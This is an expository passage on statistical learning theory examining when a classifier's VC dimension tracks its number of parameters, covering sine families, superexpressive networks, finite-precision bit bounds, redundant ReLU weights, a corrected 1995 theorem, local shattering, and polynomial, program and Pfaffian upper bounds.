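The sine family sin(ax) is smooth in both a and x, and for x between 0 and 1, changing a by some amount changes sin(ax) by no more than that amount. This Lipschitz bound prevents one number from replacing a whole plane of parameters, but it does not make the VC dimension finite, because a can be arbitrarily large. Zhang adds that smoothness offers no protection either when there are finitely many target functions, since a polynomial curve can pass through any finite list of parameter settings. Zhang concludes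 that the number of adjustable parameters means little unless one also controls their precision and the map that decodes them.

### Graph neural networks with one parameter

Neural networks can have the same property. A graph neural network takes a graph (a set of vertices, some joined by edges) as input and computes a value for each vertex from that vertex and its neighbours. In *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs*, Daniëls and Geerts (2024) built one with a single layer, one number per vertex and one parameter γ. Every vertex starts with the value 1. A vertex with n neighbours then gets the value sin((π/2)(n + 1)γ), and the network compares the sum of these values with a fixed threshold.

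The first b digits of γ in base 4 store the b labels, each as a 0 or a 1. The network has to return the j-th label for the j-th graph. In that graph, one special vertex has 4^j − 1 neighbours and every other vertex has 4^(b+1) − 1. At the other vertices the angle is a whole number of turns, so they add nothing to the total. At the special vertex the angle is (π/2)·4^j·γ. The digits of γ before the j-th contribute whole turns to this angle, the j-th contributes a quarter turn if it is 1, and the later ones together contribute at most π/6. The total is therefore at least 0.86 if the label is 1 and at most 0.5 if it is 0. This works for every b, so the VC dimension is infinite. The inputs have to be very large, though, because each graph has 4^(b+1) + 2 vertices, which is 4,194,306 for ten labels.

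Daniëls and Geerts also give a construction that replaces the sine with a piecewise linear function that is zero except for one small bump. The parameter γ is a whole number below 2^b. The j-th graph has one vertex for each whole number below 2^b whose j-th binary digit is 1, and the number of edges at the vertex encodes that whole number. The bump gives 1 at the vertex that matches γ, if there is one, and 0 everywhere else. These values add up to 1 exactly when the j-th digit of γ is 1. The graph serves as the decoding table, so a very simple network is enough as long as the graphs can grow without limit.

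### Fixed-size networks that approximate every continuous function

For inputs of bounded size, the decoding has to happen inside the network, and that depends on its activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The classical universal approximation theorems cover most activation functions and guarantee that a network can approximate any continuous function on a cube to any desired accuracy if we add enough neurons. With some special activation functions, a single architecture can approximate every such function to any desired accuracy, and only the weights change.

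Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, called such activation functions superexpressive and proved that sine and arcsine together are an example. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a result of this kind using a network whose size grows like d² for d inputs and does not depend on the accuracy. The proof uses Kolmogorov's theorem that every continuous function of d variables can be built from sums and functions of one variable, so only functions of one variable need to be approximated. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends the result to approximating a function's slopes as well as its values.

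*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the smallest network that can do this. For d inputs between 0 and 1, it has d + 1 hidden neurons and 3d + 3 parameters, so a function of two variables needs three hidden neurons and nine parameters.

Each of the first d neurons multiplies a different input by a whole number M and rounds down, which divides the cube into a grid of (M + 1)^d cells. A weighted sum then combines the d rounded numbers into a single number r, the address of the cell. The last neuron adds a very large stored integer N to r and applies the activation function, which returns a whole number for that cell. The output layer rescales this number to approximate the target function's value there. With a fine enough grid and small enough rounding steps, the error is below any chosen ε.

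The activation function makes this possible. It rounds negative inputs down, which is how the first d neurons do their rounding. For nonnegative inputs, its values list the digits of every whole number in every base, in blocks: all one-digit numbers in base 2, then all two-digit numbers in base 3, then all three-digit numbers in base 4, and so on. The second block begins at input 2 and runs through 00, 01, 02, 10, 11, 12, 20, 21, 22, with one digit for each unit of input. To store 2 for cell 0 and 1 for cell 1, we need the entry 21, which begins at input 16. With N = 16, the activation function returns 2 at N + 0 and 1 at N + 1. Every possible table of values is somewhere in the list, and N is the position of the right one. Once the grid and the range of values are fixed, N is the only part of the network that depends on the target function.

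This class has infinite VC dimension because it shatters every finite set of points in the cube, whereas sine waves shatter only well-chosen sets. For any such set and any labels of 1 and −1, some continuous function equals the labels at the points. Some setting of the network is within 1/2 of that function everywhere, so the sign of the network's output is correct at every point.

Cheng and colleagues prove that d + 1 is the minimum number of hidden neurons for d ≥ 2, at any depth and for practically any activation function. A network with only d hidden neurons either has fewer than d in its first layer or has just one hidden layer. In the first case, the input can move in some direction without changing the output. In the second, a single layer of fixed width cannot approximate every continuous function.

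A function that lists all digits in all bases looks contrived, and Cheng and colleagues themselves describe it as a lookup function rather than a practical nonlinearity. But they also give a network with a simple activation function, which rounds down for inputs of at least 0 and equals 2^t − 1 for negative t. It reads out the digits by division and needs d + 3 neurons and 2d + 8 parameters. A better defence of the rule of thumb is that people rarely use such functions. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Yarotsky proved most activation functions in practical use not to be superexpressive. (Ordinary networks can still store several labels in the digits of one weight, a technique known as bit extraction, but the number of labels is limited by the size of the network.)

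### Counting bits instead of parameters

One can object that these infinities are artefacts of ideal arithmetic, since no computer stores a number with unlimited digits. If each of the W parameters has b bits, Ng's counting argument applies with b in place of 64. There are at most 2^(bW) classifiers, so the VC dimension is at most bW. This bound holds for every formula, including the sine family and the networks of Cheng and colleagues.

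The bound severely limits models with few parameters. A sine classifier with a 64-bit frequency has VC dimension at most 64. The construction with powers of ten handles only about 15 points, because it uses up one digit per point and a 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 decimal digits. Yarotsky gives the corresponding bound for real-valued functions. If a formula with p parameters of B bits each can fit any N values of size up to M with error ε, then N·log₂(M/ε) is at most pB. Boshernitzan's formula, one of the oldest that can approximate every continuous function on an interval, has four parameters. At 64 bits each, and with errors of 1% of M, it can fit at most 38 arbitrary values.

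No bound smaller than bW holds in general. Families of 2^b one-parameter graph networks from Daniëls and Geerts shatter b graphs, so the VC dimension of each family is exactly b, the number of labels stored in γ. For a particular class, however, the bound can be far too high. Thresholds on the line with a 64-bit parameter have VC dimension 1, but the bound is 64.

Finite precision therefore gives a version of the upper claim, but the bound depends on the total number of bits. With a fixed number format, the VC dimension is at most W times the number of bits per parameter. W alone gives no bound if the format can change. One 6,400-bit parameter has the same bound as a hundred 64-bit parameters, because the total number of bits is the same.

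Cheng and colleagues show how far parameters can be exchanged for bits of memory. They consider functions whose values at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance to the power α, where α is at most 1. Any network of fixed size that approximates all such functions of d variables to within ε needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/α) bits to store its parameters for some of them. The proof is again a counting argument. By a classical theorem of Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, it takes 2^(ε^(−d/α)) different functions, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to have one within ε of every function in the class. The network needs at least that many different parameter settings, so some settings must take on the order of ε^(−d/α) bits to store.

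The network with the list of digits needs about log(1/ε) times this minimum. A second version, also with d + 1 neurons and 3d + 3 parameters, matches the minimum up to a constant by storing the differences between values in neighbouring cells instead of the values. On a fine grid, neighbouring values are at most two rounding steps apart, so each difference is one of five numbers and takes about 2.3 bits to store, however fine the rounding is.

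Cheng and colleagues built both versions in exact arithmetic for several test functions. For one of these, ½·sin(πx₁)·cos(πx₂), each network has three hidden neurons and nine parameters regardless of the accuracy. Almost all the memory is used to store the one integer.

| Guaranteed error | Grid cells | Bits in the integer, storing values | Bits in the integer, storing differences |
|---|---|---|---|
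| 1/2 | 196 | 1,497 | 462 |
| 1/8 | 2,704 | 30,834 | 6,289 |
| 1/32 | 41,209 | 631,770 | 95,699 |
| 1/128 | 649,636 | 12,544,008 | 1,508,426 |

Each halving of the error multiplies the last column by about four, as expected from the theory for d = 2 and α = 1. At an error of 1/128, even the shorter integer takes as much memory as 23,570 64-bit parameters. A conventional network stores that information in many weights of moderate length, and for shallow networks the total number of bits is about the same up to a logarithmic factor.

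Training does not remove this limit. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* also reports that Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that fixed-size networks of a related kind can be trained in practice. But if its weights are stored in a standard format, such a network has a fixed number of bits, so its accuracy on a whole class of functions stops improving once all the bits are used.

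The claim about how many parameters are needed changes in the same way. A device that can store any pattern of answers to N yes/no questions must have bW of at least N, which sets a minimum for W only once b is fixed.

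## Many parameters with a small VC dimension

Finite precision limits how far the VC dimension can exceed the number of parameters, but the VC dimension can still be far below that number. A classifier that returns 1 when x is less than a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k has k parameters. Only their sum affects the output, so this is the ordinary class of thresholds, which has VC dimension 1 for every k. For arbitrary formulas, then, the number of parameters alone gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the VC dimension.

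Nobody would write a threshold this way on purpose. Neural networks, however, contain redundant parameters as a matter of course.

### Redundant weights in networks

The extreme case is a deep network with no activation functions. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, so any number of consecutive layers is equivalent to a single layer. With 100 inputs, nine hidden layers of 100 units and one output, the network has 91,001 parameters. Its classifiers are the half-spaces in R^100 (plus the two constant classifiers), so its VC dimension is 101, the same as for a single layer.

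Activation functions prevent this collapse, but a very common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), introduces a smaller redundancy. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, w·x + b) and the next layer multiplies the result by v. Doubling w and b doubles the unit's output, and halving v cancels the change. The same works for any positive factor, so each hidden unit has one direction in which the parameters can move without changing the network's output. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes this rescaling symmetry for ReLU networks of any loop-free shape, including those with pooling or connections that skip layers.

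*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that the symmetry requires that multiplying the activation function's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh do not have this property. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for any activation function, but it produces only finitely many copies of each parameter setting and so removes no degree of freedom.

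Rescaling alone creates little redundancy. A network with 100 inputs, one layer of 50 hidden ReLU units and one output has 5,101 parameters, and the 50 redundant directions are about 1% of them. At some parameter settings, many more directions can be redundant. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the functional dimension of a setting as, roughly, the number of independent ways small changes to the parameters can change the function. Its first example is a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one ReLU output unit, which has seven parameters.

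At some parameter settings, the output is constant up to a first bend, rises to a second bend and then continues with a different slope. The positions of the two bends, the two slopes and the constant determine this function, so the functional dimension is 5, which is the seven parameters minus one for each of the two hidden units. At other settings, one hidden unit affects the total only where the output unit returns 0. The function is then 0 up to a single bend and a straight line after it. Two numbers determine this function, and the other five degrees of freedom have no effect on it.

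Turning this network into a classifier that returns 1 wherever the output is positive discards still more. The label can change at most twice along the line. A third change would need three straight pieces whose slopes alternate in sign, but with two hidden ReLUs, either one of the outer pieces is flat, or the middle slope is zero or the sum of the outer two. The network therefore cannot label four points alternately, but it can label three points in all eight ways, so its VC dimension is 3, although it has seven parameters.

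In larger networks, whole units can be redundant. *Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 2009) gives the example of a three-layer network of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. Once the second layer has enough units to compute every yes/no function of the first layer's outputs, adding more units to it adds weights but cannot raise the VC dimension.

For example, suppose the inputs are points in the plane and the first layer has three units. Each input produces one of eight patterns in the first layer, and there are only 256 ways to give the eight patterns yes/no labels. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, each first-layer unit labels m points in at most (em/3)³ ways. The whole network therefore produces at most 256·(em/3)⁹ labellings, which is less than 2^m when m = 60. So the VC dimension is at most 59 however many units the second layer has, even when it has 1,000 units and W is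 5,010.

### Different parameters, different classifiers

In all these examples, many settings of the parameters give the same classifier. The lower claim can also fail without this redundancy, when different settings always give different classifiers.

A class with many parameters can have a small VC dimension even when every parameter setting gives a different classifier. Interleaving the digits of k real numbers encodes them as a single real number, and no two lists of k numbers get the same code. If we use the code as a threshold on the line, we get a class with k parameters in which different settings give different classifiers. Its VC dimension is still 1, because every classifier in the class is a threshold.

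This code is discontinuous, as any code must be if it gives a different threshold for each setting of two parameters. Suppose the threshold depended continuously on the parameters. As they move around a circle in the parameter plane, the current threshold minus the threshold at the opposite point of the circle also varies continuously. After half a turn the two points have swapped places, so the difference has changed sign and must have been zero somewhere on the way. Two different settings then share a threshold. The same argument works for any k ≥ 2 parameters, because their space also contains a circle. Since continuity is enough to rule out the trick for thresholds, it is reasonable to hope that some form of smoothness would make the lower claim hold in general.

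### The 1995 theorem and its correction

Lee, Bartlett and Williamson announced a theorem of this kind in *Lower Bounds on the VC-Dimension of Smoothly Parametrized Function Classes* (1994) and gave it again in their 1995 journal article, *Lower Bounds on the VC Dimension of Smoothly Parameterized Function Classes*. Each classifier compares a function f(θ, x) with a fixed threshold, where θ is the list of parameters and f depends smoothly on θ. Its decision boundary separates the inputs labelled 1 from those labelled 0. According to the theorem, the VC dimension is at least k if the parameter space contains a k-dimensional manifold (a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional counterpart) on which every setting of θ has a different decision boundary.

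This test would have been convenient, because one could check that a model's parameters are not redundant instead of constructing a shattered set for each new model. Lee and colleagues used it to derive lower bounds proportional to W for two-layer networks with certain smooth activation functions and for radial basis function networks, whose units respond most strongly near a centre. These bounds implied that the number of examples needed to learn these classes, in the distribution-free sense, is at least proportional to W.

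In *Correction to 'Lower Bounds on the VC-Dimension of Smoothly Parametrized Function Classes'*, Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1997) wrote that their proof was wrong and that, under the conditions they had stated, uniqueness of decision boundaries does not have the relationship to VC dimension they had claimed. Repairing the proof therefore could not save the theorem. *Lower Bound on VC-Dimension by Local Shattering* (Erlich, Chazan and colleagues, 1997), published in the same issue of *Neural Computation*, also called the theorem incorrect and proved one that could replace it in the applications.

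The digit code shows how such a theorem can fail for a smooth formula. Take two parameters a and b between 0 and 1, and let c be the number whose binary digits alternate between those of a and those of b. (Where a number has two binary expansions, as with 0.1000… and 0.0111…, use the one that ends in zeros.) From any fixed a and b, a small enough change can make c drop suddenly, as when a falls from one half to just below it and its first digit goes from 1 to 0, but it can't make c rise suddenly. So if x is greater than c, it stays greater when a, b and x all change by a small enough amount, which means that the triples (a, b, x) with x > c form an open set.

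For every open set, there is an infinitely differentiable function that is positive on the set and zero outside it (a theorem usually credited to Hassler Whitney). So there is a function f(a, b, x), infinitely differentiable in all three variables, that is positive when x > c and zero otherwise. The classifier that returns 1 where f is positive is again a threshold on the line, at c. Each setting of the two parameters gives a different boundary, but the VC dimension is 1. The same construction works for any k.

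The sudden drops in c are still there, but f is so flat that they don't show. Since f is never negative, it is at a minimum wherever it is zero, including at every point of the decision boundary, and all its first derivatives are zero there. These derivatives therefore give no information about how the boundary moves when the parameters change, so a proof that relies on them fails.

### Local shattering

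The theorem by Erlich and colleagues sounds almost the same as the one it replaced. In both, the claim is that the VC dimension is at least k if no two settings on a k-dimensional manifold share a decision boundary. The difference must lie in the technical conditions, and local shattering shows what such conditions need to achieve.

A class shatters points locally if small changes to one setting of its parameters produce every labelling of those points. Axis-aligned rectangles locally shatter four points arranged in a diamond, starting from the square whose sides pass through the points.

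In general, suppose a model has k parameters, and k points x₁, …, x_k lie exactly on its decision boundary at the setting θ₀, so that f(θ₀, xᵢ) = 0 for each i. The gradient at xᵢ lists the rates at which f(θ, xᵢ) changes with each parameter at θ₀. If the k gradients are linearly independent, the inverse function theorem applies to the map from θ to the k values f(θ, x₁), …, f(θ, x_k), so this map reaches every list of k sufficiently small numbers near θ₀. Those lists include every combination of positive and negative signs, so settings near θ₀ shatter the k points.

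Distinct boundaries guarantee such points if we add one condition, that f passes through zero at a nonzero rate as x crosses the boundary. Suppose the boundary points never supply k independent gradients. Choose a neighbourhood of parameter settings throughout which the number of independent gradients is at its maximum. At each setting in that neighbourhood, some direction in parameter space is perpendicular to all the gradients, so moving θ in that direction does not change f at any boundary point, to first order. Since f has a nonzero slope across the boundary, the boundary does not move to first order either. Following these directions from one setting to the next traces out a curve of settings with the same boundary, which contradicts the assumption that different settings have different boundaries. The argument does not apply to the digit example because its f has zero slope at the boundary.

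This gives a provable version of the lower claim, with two changes. The bound counts the largest number of parameters that can vary without repeating a boundary, so it excludes redundant parameters. It can also be slightly lower than the VC dimension, because small changes to one setting of the parameters don't produce labellings that need a distant setting. For half-planes the bound is 2, the number of degrees of freedom, while the VC dimension is 3. For intervals of length 1 the bound is 1, while the VC dimension is 2.

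ReLU networks need separate treatment because a ReLU has a corner at zero. In *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2024) proved a local result for ReLU networks with a single real-valued output, using a variant of the pseudo-dimension, the counterpart of VC dimension for real-valued functions. At a given parameter setting, this variant is the largest number of inputs at which arbitrarily small parameter changes can push the outputs up or down in every combination. For almost every setting, it is at least the functional dimension, which is the largest number of independent gradients over any finite set of inputs. They conjecture that the two are equal.

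We can use the same gradients to count how many parameters matter on a particular dataset. A network with one output has m gradients on m training points, so at most m independent directions in parameter space can change its outputs on those points to first order. If such a network has a million parameters and 1,000 training points, at least 999,000 independent directions do not change its outputs on the training set to first order. These directions are redundant for the dataset but not necessarily for the class, since most of them may still change the network's outputs on other inputs.

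### Networks with VC dimension at least proportional to W

For many standard networks, the lower claim is true up to a constant factor, and the evidence does not depend on the 1995 theorem. Bartlett proved in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks* (1993) that the VC dimension is at least proportional to the number of weights for all two-layer threshold networks with real inputs and for some fully connected three-layer ones.

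Anthony and Bartlett give an explicit lower bound on the VC dimension of two-layer networks with n inputs and k threshold units in the first layer, where n is at least 3 and k is at most 2^(n+1)/(n² + n + 2). Such a network has W = nk + 2k + 1 parameters and a VC dimension of at least nk + 1, which is more than 3W/5. For example, with 10 inputs and 18 first-layer units, W is 217 and the VC dimension is at least 181. The bound holds even if every input coordinate is 0 or 1.

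The proof again uses local shattering, which can be illustrated on an ordinary cube. The three neighbours of the corner (0, 0, 0) lie on the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, and the three neighbours of the opposite corner (1, 1, 1) lie on the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 2. The network has two first-layer units with these planes as their boundaries. Each unit returns 0 on the side of its own corner, and the output is 1 only when both units return 1. Tilting or shifting the first plane slightly can put any chosen subset of its three points on the 0 side without affecting the other three points. The same is true of the second plane, so the network shatters the six points. Reversing both units and changing the output threshold still gives every labelling of these points, but changes the label of (0, 0, 0) from 0 to 1. The network therefore shatters seven points with 11 parameters. In n dimensions, the construction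 uses k corners that differ from one another in at least three coordinates, and each unit controls the labels of the n neighbours of its corner.

This bound still holds when smoother units replace the threshold units. Anthony and Bartlett show that if an activation function tends to 0 on one side and to 1 on the other, a network with it in the hidden layers can produce every labelling of a finite set that the threshold network can, because multiplying a unit's weights by a large number makes the curve as steep as necessary. The difference of two ReLUs can approximate a step in the same way. Replacing each threshold unit with a pair of ReLUs nearly doubles the number of parameters, so the lower bound for the resulting two-layer ReLU network is still more than 3W/10.

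This imitation requires large weights, but in their correction Lee and colleagues gave a new proof that tanh networks have VC dimension at least proportional to W even when every parameter must be smaller than some arbitrarily small limit. On inputs of moderate size, a tanh unit with tiny weights uses only the nearly straight middle part of its curve, so the whole network is close to a linear classifier. The bound still holds because a label depends on the sign of the output and not on its size, and gradients can be linearly independent however short they are.

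The shape of the network still matters. For the three-layer threshold networks with surplus units, Anthony and Bartlett report that the VC dimension is at least a constant times W if the number of second-layer units is below a fixed exponential function of the number of first-layer units.

The bound for radial basis function networks also holds without the faulty theorem. Erlich and colleagues say that their theorem can replace the faulty one everywhere Lee, Bartlett and Williamson had used it. Later, *Radial Basis Function Neural Networks Have Superlinear VC Dimension* raised the bound from order W to order W log k, where k is the number of units, for every standard network of this type that is of reasonable size.

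## Upper bounds for parameters that enter through polynomials and similar functions

The sine family shatters sets of every size only because nothing limits how often sin(ax) changes sign as the parameter a varies. When a formula does limit these changes, the number of parameters again gives an upper bound on the VC dimension, though a weaker one. If W parameters enter through a polynomial of degree D, the VC dimension is at most of order W log D. Similar arguments cover short programs and formulas with exponentials. The bounds get worse as the formulas get more general, and the most general results establish only that the VC dimension is finite.

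### Counting regions of parameter space

The proofs swap the usual roles of inputs and parameters. Fix m points x₁, …, x_m and let the parameters θ vary. Each point becomes a condition on θ, because xᵢ gets the label 1 exactly where f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0. The boundaries of these m conditions cut the space of parameter settings into regions, and no label changes inside a region. The class therefore produces at most as many labellings as there are regions, and it needs at least 2^m regions to shatter the points. (A setting exactly on a boundary could add a labelling. Replacing the 0 in every condition with a tiny negative number moves such settings into the interior of a region and keeps all the labellings, so the count still holds.)

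With one parameter, the regions are intervals. A polynomial of degree D in one variable has at most D zeros, so m points give at most mD zeros, which divide the line into at most mD + 1 intervals. Shattering the m points then requires 2^m ≤ mD + 1. This allows at most one point when D = 1 and only 13 when D = 1,000.

For example, the half-planes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + 1 ≥ 0 have two parameters. Each data point gives a line in the plane of pairs (w₁, w₂), and three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions. Three points have eight labellings, so the class cannot shatter them. In general, m lines make at most 1 + m + C(m, 2) regions, one for the plane itself, one for each line and one for each crossing point.

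Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, extended this way of counting to curved boundaries in W dimensions. After small shifts, no more than W boundaries meet at any point. The number of regions is then at most the total number of connected pieces in all the intersections of j boundaries, with j running from 0 to W. There are at most (em/W)^W ways to choose up to W of the m boundaries. If the boundaries come from polynomials of degree D, the number of pieces in each intersection is at most a constant times D, raised to the power W. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, use a slightly sharpened version, in which m polynomials of degree at most D in W variables, with m ≥ W, give at most

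2(2emD/W)^W

different labellings.

To turn this into a bound on the VC dimension, suppose the class shatters m = cW points. Then 2^(cW) ≤ 2(2ecD)^W, and taking W-th roots and logarithms gives

c ≤ log₂c + log₂D + 2.45 + 1/W.

Since log₂c grows much more slowly than c, the ratio c is at most of order log D, or a constant if D = 1. The VC dimension is therefore at most of order W log D.

For W = 10 and D = 2, the bound is about 2^61.5 labellings when m = 61, which is more than the 2^61 needed to shatter 61 points. When m = 62 it is only about 2^61.7, so no such class shatters 62 points. Other degrees give the following limits for ten parameters.

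| Degree D | Most points that ten parameters could shatter, by this bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 4 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

These limits are loose. For D = 1 the boundaries are flat, and 11 of them cut ten-dimensional space into at most 2^11 − 1 regions, so the true limit is 10 points, not 48. But the bound has the right order of growth and depends only mildly on the degree. If D is fixed, the VC dimension is at most a constant times W, which is the upper bound that Ng and others teach.

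The factor log D is more than slack in the estimate. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, showed this with de Bruijn sequences, which are strings of 0s and 1s that contain every string of some shorter length exactly once. For example, 0001011100 contains each of the eight strings of length three. If we number its positions from 0, the 1s are at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Let the classifier return 1 when

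(x + a − 3)(x + a − 5)(x + a − 6)(x + a − 7) = 0.

The points 0, 1 and 2 then get the labels at positions a, a + 1 and a + 2 of the sequence. Setting a = 3 gives 1, 0, 1, and the values of a from 0 to 7 give all eight labellings, so one parameter in a polynomial of degree 4 can shatter three points. The formula contains the table of labels, and the parameter only selects where to start reading it. Shattering v points this way needs a polynomial of degree D = 2^(v−1), so the VC dimension is at least 1 + log₂D. Goldberg and Jerrum combined W such parameters to get classes with VC dimension of order W log D.

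Basu and Parida (2024) proved bounds for polynomials whose variables are confined to a set defined by polynomial equations. Their bounds depend on the dimension and degree of that set but not on the number of coordinates. For instance, the 10,000 entries of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 1 have only 199 degrees of freedom, so the dimension used in the bounds is 199.

### Formulas and programs

Most classifiers test more than one inequality. Goldberg and Jerrum considered any formula that combines s different polynomial equations or inequalities of degree at most D with "and", "or" and "not". They proved that the VC dimension is less than 2W·log₂(8eDs). The proof counts regions as before, but each of the m points now contributes s boundaries instead of one. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates in an input.

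Their example is the class of unions of k balls in n dimensions. Each union has k(n + 1) parameters, and checking whether a point belongs to it means testing k inequalities of degree 2. The VC dimension of the class is at most 2k(n + 1)·log₂(16ek) and at least k(n + 1). In 1995 they did not know which bound was closer to the true value. In 2018 Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa proved that the logarithm is necessary for unions of half-spaces when n ≥ 4. It is therefore necessary for unions of balls too, since a large enough ball picks out the same points from a finite set as a half-space does, and so the upper bound has the right order for n ≥ 4.

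Many classifiers are easier to write as programs than as formulas. Suppose a program takes W parameters and an input and returns a label after at most t steps. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers, or compares two numbers and branches on the result. Goldberg and Jerrum proved that the VC dimension is then at most of order Wt. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives the explicit bound 4W(t + 2).

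Running time affects the bound because a short program can compute a polynomial of very high degree. Squaring a number 20 times takes 20 steps and raises it to the power 2^20, or about a million. In t steps the degree can reach 2^t, and the branches can lead to as many as 2^t different comparisons. Putting D = 2^t and s = 2^t into the bound for formulas gives 2W(2t + log₂(8e)), which is of order Wt. The growth is linear in t because the bound depends on the logarithms of D and s.

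Goldberg and Jerrum also built programs that reach this order. Each of W parameters stores t binary digits, Wt in total, and the correct label for the input 2^−i is the i-th digit. The program finds the parameter that holds this digit, then brings the digit to the front by repeated doubling. This takes on the order of t steps if t is at least W. A real number has unlimited digits, but in Goldberg and Jerrum's account, the information a program can extract from it with ordinary arithmetic is proportional to the program's running time.

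A program can pack several parameters into one by storing all Wt digits in a single number. By the theorem, it then needs a longer running time, of at least order Wt, to shatter the same points.

The theorem fails if a single step can round down to a whole number, written ⌊ ⌋. With x = 2^(j−1), the expression ⌊2xy⌋ − 2⌊xy⌋ is the j-th binary digit of y. A program can compute it in a few steps however large j is, so one parameter y gives infinite VC dimension, as it does with sine. Goldberg and Jerrum judged that their conditions still cover "almost all continuously parameterized concept classes one might reasonably wish to consider". One can check whether a class is reasonable in this sense by looking at which operations its program uses and how many.

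The conditions cover some elaborate classifiers, such as those that decide whether a polygon is similar to a given polygon. Two polygons count as similar if every point of each lies within distance r of some point of the other. The parameters are r and the coordinates of the given polygon's corners, and the inputs are themselves polygons. Nobody had a formula for the VC dimension of this class, but a known algorithm computes the distance between polygons in polynomial time, so the VC dimension is at most a polynomial in the numbers of corners.

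This generality makes the bound larger than the rule of thumb suggests. A program that uses all its parameters takes at least on the order of W steps, so the bound is at least of order W², and a more careful count gives a smaller bound for particular networks. Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Data-Driven Numerical Linear Algebra*, refined the theorem by using the degree and number of different comparisons directly instead of inferring them from the running time. For example, finding the smallest of r linear expressions takes about r steps, but it involves fewer than r² different comparisons, all of degree 1, so the bound drops from order Wr to order W log r. Researchers still use this version, for instance in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026), which concerns choosing a learning method's settings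 from data.

### Exponentials and Pfaffian functions

Neither theorem covers the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then the standard activation function for neural networks, because no finite sequence of arithmetic steps computes an exponential exactly. Goldberg and Jerrum offered an S-shaped substitute built from ratios of polynomials and left exponentials as an open problem. Macintyre and Sontag had shown in 1993 that sigmoid networks have finite VC dimension, but they gave no bound.

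Karpinski and Macintyre, in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, solved the problem by asking what the region count really needs from polynomials. It needs a single number B. Take up to W of the boundaries, one for each equation, and shift them slightly so that they meet cleanly. B is a limit on the number of connected pieces in their intersection, whichever data points produced the boundaries. If the formula tests the signs of s infinitely differentiable functions, then the VC dimension is at most

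2·log₂B + (16 + 2·log₂s)·W.

A theorem of John Milnor allows B = 2(2D)^W for polynomials, which again gives a result of order W log D when s is fixed. For any other family of functions, we need to find a suitable B.

Exponentials allow a finite B because they do not oscillate. A sum of q terms c₁e^(a₁y) + … + c_qe^(a_qy) with different exponents has at most q − 1 zeros, unless all the coefficients are zero. The proof is by induction on q. Dividing the sum by its last exponential keeps its zeros and turns the last term into a constant. The derivative of the quotient then has only q − 1 terms, so by induction it has at most q − 2 zeros. The derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so the original sum has at most q − 1. This argument does not work for sine, because differentiation never eliminates a sine term.

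Askold Khovanskii extended this argument to many variables and to a larger family, the Pfaffian functions. We build them from a chain of functions f₁, f₂, …, f_q in which every derivative of fᵢ is a polynomial in the variables and the functions f₁ to fᵢ. A derivative may therefore involve the function itself and earlier ones, but no later ones. A Pfaffian function is any polynomial in the variables and the functions of such a chain. Lezeau and Lotz (2026), in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, list several simple chains:

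| Function | Chain | Why it qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| e^x | e^x | its derivative is itself |
| sigmoid σ | σ | its derivative is σ(1 − σ) |
| tanh | tanh | its derivative is 1 − tanh² |
| arctan | g = 1/(1 + x²), then arctan | the derivatives are −2xg² and g |

Sine and cosine do not form a chain, because the derivative of each is the other (up to sign), so the derivative of whichever comes first depends on the later one. No other chain on the whole line produces sine either, because a Pfaffian function there has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Between −π and π, the functions f₁ = tan(x/2), whose derivative is (1 + f₁²)/2, and f₂ = 1/(1 + f₁²), whose derivative is −f₁f₂, form a chain, and sin x = 2f₁f₂. For a longer interval, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, divide the angle by a factor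 k large enough to make it fit, then recover the original sine with a multiple-angle formula. The resulting polynomial has degree at most 3k, a bound that grows with the number of oscillations.

Sums, products and compositions of Pfaffian functions are Pfaffian, so the function computed by a network of sigmoid units is also Pfaffian. Karpinski and Macintyre proved that a sigmoid network with W parameters and u computing units has VC dimension at most of order (Wu)². The square comes from Khovanskii's bound on the number of pieces, which contains the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2) for q exponentials. Each data point adds u exponentials, and the proof uses up to W data points at a time, so q is about Wu and the logarithm of the factor is about (Wu)²/2. Since u can be of order W, the bound in terms of W alone is of order W⁴.

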